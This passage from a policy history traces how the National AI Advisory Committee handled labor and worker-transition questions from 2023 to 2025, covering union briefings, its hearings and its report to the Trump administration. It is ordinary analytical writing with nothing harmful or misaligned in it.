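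This approach is limited because only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. A rule that sends researchers to unions would reach bus drivers and some hotel staff much more easily than most of the low-wage workers discussed in the four-member statement. Stronger bargaining laws might change that over time, which may be why the statement includes them.

In the article, Ballantyne and colleagues also asked for better regional data on jobs, regular federal updates on occupations at risk from automation, and more information on the technology that employers use. Ballantyne therefore probably wanted the labor market data proposal in the Year One workforce chapter, and did not accept it merely as a concession to the rest of the committee. The chapter did not include the bargaining rights that the article called for alongside better data.

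Records of NAIAC's own meetings add little to this. The draft agenda for September 4, 2024 (NAIAC, 2024) lists Ballantyne as co-moderator of a panel on just transitions but does not include her views.

### Did the statement influence the White House?

The four-member statement is the last entry in the list of adopted advice in NAIAC's Year Two report, from May 2024. NAIAC filed it under the heading "NAIAC action" and described it as supporting a rights-based approach "including worker rights and participation". The heading overstated the committee's support, because the statement was a minority's criticism of a NAIAC report and was published with a notice that it did not represent the committee. The statement also never asked for workers to participate in developing AI, unless the phrase about participatory audits counts.

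NAIAC paired the statement with two measures. The first was section 2 of the 2023 AI executive order, in which President Biden wrote that employers should not use AI in ways that "undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue worker surveillance" or create new health and safety risks. The second was a March 2024 memo in which the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to evaluate AI systems that might affect people's rights or safety before using them. The measures overlap with the statement, particularly on surveillance and impact assessments.

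It shows agreement, but it is weak evidence that NAIAC influenced the administration. The White House had already set out these principles in the Blueprint, published seven months before the Year One report, and the four signatories had named the Blueprint as their model. The administration did not need NAIAC to suggest the principles. In spring 2023, officials had also begun asking the public about automated surveillance of workers.

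The order went further than the four-member statement on collective bargaining, the point that mattered most to unions. Vanessa Holtgrewe of IATSE, the union for stage and film crews, quoted the order's principle that "all workers need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". The statement doesn't mention bargaining, so that idea must have come from elsewhere.

Unions also made their case directly to senior officials, who met eleven labor participants, including Ballantyne, in a listening session on June 30, 2023. The White House described the session in a notice dated July 3. Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, attended, as did officials from the National Economic Council and the Vice President's office. Union leaders said that tools for tracking the pace and quality of work were often inaccurate and tended to increase stress.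 They also gave examples of AI easing the physical toll of repetitive or dangerous tasks. They wanted workers to take part in decisions about how employers deploy AI.

These concerns match the order's wording on job quality, health, surveillance and a seat at the table better than the four-member statement does. That makes the direct route the more likely explanation, though the evidence is only a similarity in wording. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers spoke to NAIAC in October 2022, attended the White House session, and was present when Biden signed the order, according to The Washington Times (2023). Ballantyne also had access, both as a NAIAC member and as an AFL-CIO official. Even if Ballantyne influenced the order, the committee may have played no part.

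### What happened to the worker provisions

The principles in section 2 guided federal agencies and created no rights an employee could enforce against a private company. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Secretary of Labor to publish principles and best practices employers could use to reduce AI's harm to their staff. The Labor Department issued eight principles in May 2024 and best practices that October. It put worker empowerment first, saying that workers and their representatives should have genuine input into the design, testing and use of AI at work. The principles also covered human oversight, openness about monitoring and care with workers' data. The guidance was close to what Ballantyne had been arguing for, but employers did not have to follow it.

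When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, private employees therefore lost little they could have used in court. Existing laws on wages, discrimination and the right to organize still applied to decisions employers made with software. The larger loss was the federal commitment to promote the principles. The budget office replaced its memo in April 2025 but kept requiring agencies to test and assess "high-impact" AI before using it, so part of what NAIAC had matched with the four-member statement outlasted the order.

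The four had asked for legislation because they thought executive action was not enough. The Technology Institute was still asking for it in spring 2026, when it helped lead a letter urging Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The letter, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), warned that employers' use of AI without guardrails could jeopardize workers' rights.

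## The worker transition work of 2023 to 2025 and what followed

After its first report, NAIAC gradually widened its work on jobs from training to what it called a "just transition". Ballantyne co-chaired the group in charge of this work. The group held three hearings in 2024 but had made no formal recommendation by January 2025, when the committee wrote to the incoming Trump administration, mainly about coordinating programs for displaced workers.

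### The union briefing of June 2023

Seven people from the labor movement briefed the committee on June 27, 2023, in a session that also covered education, immigration and trade. NAIAC's Year Two report lists them as Brett Gibson and Eric Gottwald of the AFL-CIO, Erica Fein of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, Faraz Khan of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, Dan Mauer of the Communications Workers of America, Rob Weil of the American Federation of Teachers, and Michael Wasser of the Department for Professional Employees, a coalition of unions within the AFL-CIO.

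All seven speakers came from Ballantyne's federation, the AFL-CIO, or its member unions. The Service Employees International Union, which represents many janitors and home care aides, was outside the AFL-CIO at the time and isn't on the list. Ballantyne may well have helped arrange the session, but the report doesn't mention who chose the speakers. It links to a recording but doesn't summarize their arguments.

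NAIAC wrote that its papers grew directly out of its public sessions. This is plausible for the civil rights briefings it held the same month. In November 2023 it published findings on how AI affects women, Black Americans, disabled Americans and several other groups, many of which had representatives at those briefings. The committee's list of papers includes no comparable findings for the union session.

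### Two recommendations on work

In autumn 2023, NAIAC made two recommendations on work. The first, in October, called on the federal government to launch a "Second Chance Skills and Opportunity Moonshot", a major effort to support adults who need another chance to gain skills and find good jobs. The committee was optimistic for two reasons. Some evidence suggested that generative AI helps middling performers most at professional tasks such as writing, perhaps enough for them to catch up with the best. Employers were also increasingly hiring for skills, and people could combine short courses into larger qualifications.

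The evidence on writing only partly supports this proposal, because it is about people who already do professional work. An adult without credentials would have to get such a job before the software could help. And if AI does make average writers as good as the best ones, an employer might hire fewer writers or pay them less, and a union would want a say in that decision. NAIAC's summary of the recommendation includes no role for unions.

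The second recommendation was for older workers, particularly veterans, military spouses and caregivers. NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023) asked the administration to counter myths about older people's fitness for high-tech jobs and to promote their value to the economy. It also asked officials to help these workers change careers and to secure "measurable commitments from employers" on hiring, mentoring, training and working conditions, but it gave unions no role in this plan either.

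In its case for the campaign, NAIAC described long-term unemployment among older people and the drop in earnings that many veterans face, but did not explain how AI would change either problem. A campaign against myths also does little for older applicants whom hiring software has already rejected. NAIAC left out this software, although the Year One report had warned that such tools can discriminate illegally.

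The employer commitments were the most useful part because outsiders could check whether companies had kept them. But NAIAC didn't propose who should check, or any consequence for companies that broke them. A union contract can provide both where one exists. The committee issued both recommendations as a body, so they are poor evidence of what Ballantyne thought about leaving unions out.

### The plan to go beyond reskilling

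By February 2024, the workforce group that Ballantyne co-chaired with Trooper Sanders had four projects. According to NAIAC's minutes, the group wanted more accurate measures of labor output in an economy that uses AI, and a new model for education after high school. It also planned to work on "worker protections and enforcement" and to shift the focus of worker support from training in AI tools to a just transition. American unions developed the idea of a just transition for workers who might lose their jobs because of environmental rules. They argued that these workers should not bear the burden of the change alone and should have a say in how it happens.

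NAIAC published a fuller plan in May, in the Year Two report. The group planned to go beyond "today's narrow reliance on reskilling" in responding to economic disruption. It still wanted people to gain skills while employed, but it also wanted to make it easier to move to a better job and to explore ways of giving workers the money and time to prepare. A warehouse worker with rent to pay can't take six months off for a course, even a free one. The group had not yet chosen among remedies such as paid leave or income support.

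The plan also called for measures of well-being and quality of life beside gross domestic product (GDP), which counts the value of what an economy produces. If a company replaces half its staff with software and sells as much as before, its contribution to GDP may not fall, even though the people it laid off lose their wages. The group wanted statistics that would show where output and workers' livelihoods were diverging. In February it had described the project much more narrowly, as measuring labor output.

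This was an advance on the two autumn recommendations, which had relied on skills, publicity and employers' goodwill. However, worker protections and enforcement, one of the group's four projects in February, had disappeared from its plan by May. The Year Two report assigned "worker rights" to the group on safety, trust and rights, where Janet Haven was a co-chair and Liz O'Sullivan a member. Both had signed the four-member statement with Ballantyne, so they were sympathetic to the subject. But their group also had to cover AI safety testing, data privacy and audits, and Ballantyne did not belong to it. As in the committee's first year, Ballantyne's group dealt with people who might lose their jobs, while another group had the main responsibility for rights.

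It is also hard to tell how much of the plan came from Ballantyne. The term "just transition" suggests a labor influence. But Sanders had run Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits, and could just as easily have proposed the part about money and time. The plan for the group does not mention unions or collective bargaining.

### Three hearings without a union speaker

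The committee had no workforce paper ready that spring. NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) for May 2 has nine items for deliberation, on subjects such as police technology, science, procurement and AI safety, and none of them is about work. The workforce group was still gathering evidence through public hearings. These are the people NAIAC listed for them in 2024:

| Hearing | Speakers | Role of the co-chairs |
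|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Ifeoma Ajunwa, Emory University; Justin Brown, Center for Public Sector AI; Michael Ellison, CodePath; Christophe Combemale, Carnegie Mellon University | Sanders moderated |
| August 1 | Stuart Andreason, Burning Glass Institute; Stephanie Bell, Partnership on AI; Trey Causey, Indeed; Will Raderman, Niskanen Center | Sanders opened and closed the session |
| September 4 | Gil Alterovitz, Department of Veterans Affairs; Darnell Epps, Thurgood Industries; Nicole Smith, Georgetown University; John Soroushian, Bipartisan Policy Center | Sanders and Ballantyne moderated |

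The April hearing was about the "building blocks" of a just transition. NAIAC's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2024) lists information, training, help with essential needs and access to dignified work among them. Ajunwa was the speaker closest to Ballantyne's main subjects, having written *The Quantified Worker*, a book about how employers measure and monitor their staff. The Year Two report lists only the other three speakers, so Combemale may not have appeared.

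For the next two hearings, the group looked for "worker-first approaches" to lifelong careers. In NAIAC's *Agenda* (2024) for August, the group reasoned that jobs with dignity and room to move up help workers and make the economy more competitive, and it wanted to hear from "organizations, experts, workers, and employers". The August panel had two people from research and policy organizations, one from a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together on AI, and one from a job search company. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) for September lists a federal official, a company founder, an economist and a policy analyst.

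None of the twelve came from a union, and NAIAC listed none of them as a rank-and-file worker. There may be an innocent explanation. The committee had heard from seven labor representatives a year earlier, Ballantyne could raise labor's concerns as moderator, and a union may have turned down an invitation. Still, the hearings were on an idea that unions had developed, and one of its two parts is that workers should have a say.

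The speakers' arguments are harder to establish. By January 2025, the committee's web page had video of the August and September hearings, but the written summaries were still "coming soon" (NAIAC, 2025). The agendas list who was due to speak and on what subject, but they don't show whether anyone discussed surveillance or bargaining, or what Ballantyne asked the September panel.

Unions were also missing from the committee's wider consultation that summer, which repeated one held in June 2023. NAIAC's *Community Engagement Listening Sessions* (2024), the agenda for three days of briefings in July, lists "trade and union" among the speakers' fields, but the 14 speakers it names came from civil rights, disability, technology and business groups.

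According to NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) for July 10, Aurum Linh of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, asked for protection of the right to strike against "retaliatory job automation". A strike works because the employer needs the strikers back, so a company that can replace them with software has less reason to settle. Another speaker, Susan Scott Parker, wanted federal agencies to test personnel software together and work out best practices. Because regulation takes time, Parker suggested putting "buyer beware" warnings on such products in the meantime.

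Six committee members attended that day, including Sanders and Fred Oswald from the workforce group. Ballantyne did not attend. The members asked how companies choose personnel software and how people can find out about harm from surveillance when developers know so much more than they do. So the committee was still interested in how employers use AI, even though its workforce group's plan no longer covered it.

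### The missing proceedings

The hearings led to a document called *AI and Just Transitions for American Workers*. NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024) lists a draft among the papers for approval at the October 10 meeting in San Diego. NIST's archive list of the committee's published work, *NAIAC* (2025), dates the final version to the same month, so the members presumably approved it.

The document has the same title as the August and September panels, so it probably summarizes them. NIST classed it as "non-decisional", so it did not carry the committee's formal advice to the President. The archive list marks it "Unavailable online", but readers can request a copy by email. NIST did link to the companion proceedings on civil society and human rights, which came up for approval at the same meeting.

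The proceedings are the closest the workforce group came to a finished product in 2024. The archive list runs to January 21, 2025, and its last recommendation specifically about work is the campaign for older workers from November 2023. The list includes nothing on new measures of well-being, or on money and time for workers to prepare. The proceedings may discuss these ideas, but a summary of what panelists said would not commit NAIAC to any of them.

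### The report to the Trump administration

By then the committee was turning to its advice for the next President. The San Diego agenda set aside nearly two and a half hours for a planned transition report, and about an hour for updates from all the groups and the approval of their papers. The meeting was a month before the election, so the committee had started the report without knowing who the next President would be.

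The draft that NAIAC (2025) prepared by January 22 was titled *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*. The law firm Akin summarized its proposals in Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues*. There were fifteen, in ten areas:

| Area | What NAIAC recommended |
|---|---|
| Workforce | Coordinate federal, state and local work and hold a summit; plan support for displaced workers across agencies |
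| Public awareness | Run a national campaign on basic understanding of AI |
| Education | Adapt NIST's risk framework for schools; hold "Education Hackathons" |
| Science | Create a funding strategy for AI across research agencies |
| Health | Set up a subcommittee on health data; revive a task force on health technology |
| Government | Fully staff the National AI Initiative Office and other AI leadership posts |
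| Small business and nonprofits | Start a task force to share tools and examples |
| Governance | Publish methods for testing the security of models; fund NIST and its AI Safety Institute |
| The American people | Announce public priorities for AI at the Paris summit; ask the public for its own |
| Law enforcement | Create a White House task force on threats to people's digital safety |

The summit on "AI and American prosperity" was to take place within the administration's first year. The other workforce proposal was a strategy to "streamline" training and support for people who had lost jobs to AI or were at risk of losing them. Support could include the money and time that Ballantyne and Sanders's group had wanted to explore, but "streamline" suggests organizing existing programs better. Neither proposal mentions unions, surveillance or an employer's duty to consult anyone. The full report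 has more detail than Akin's summary, so some of the group's ideas may still appear in its discussion of the two proposals.

The new President's priorities probably explain part of this. Trump had just revoked the 2023 AI executive order, and a committee that wanted to be heard had reason to stress common ground. FedScoop reported that Miriam Vogel, the chair, said the panel wanted to "commend" the administration for its public commitment on AI. But the law that created NAIAC already framed work in terms of training and displacement. Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) cites a person familiar with the report who said that the priorities, including workforce, followed "the statutory mandate".

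The committee voted for the draft on January 28, 2025. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) set aside 50 minutes to deliberate and vote, and names no member except Vogel. Ballantyne was still a committee member and a co-chair of the workforce group, so she may have helped write the section on work. But neither Akin's summary nor the agenda shows whether she attended or how she voted. In March, Nextgov/FCW reported that the committee had voted on a final version, which would go to NIST and the Secretary of Commerce and then to the White House.

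### After the terms ended

The terms of Ballantyne and the other remaining original members expired in April 2025, leaving only the four members added in September 2024, whose terms ran to September 2027. To reach the legal minimum of nine, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to reappoint former members or appoint new ones. It is unclear whether that happened, or whether any other federal advisory body on AI had a union member in 2025 or 2026.

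Ballantyne's seat on the law enforcement subcommittee formally kept the labor movement represented among federal AI advisers for almost another year, but Ballantyne left the Technology Institute around this time. The departure was probably between January 2025, when NAIAC still listed Ballantyne as the institute's director, and Lauren McFerran's appointment in February 2026, though official rosters can be out of date.

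On October 15, 2025, the AFL-CIO published a white paper calling on employers, AI developers and the government to put workers at the center of the national conversation about AI (Brill, 2025, *AFL-CIO AI Plan Lays Out Worker-Centered Approach To Tech*). According to The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches “Workers First Initiative on AI”*, the federation wanted strong safeguards for jobs, data and rights, and said AI was too important to leave "solely in the hands of Big Tech CEOs and billionaires."

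The federation was addressing the companies that build and use AI as well as the government. Its unions can pursue some of these safeguards through collective bargaining without waiting for the federal government to act. Most American workers have no union, so they would still depend on legislation or their employers' goodwill.
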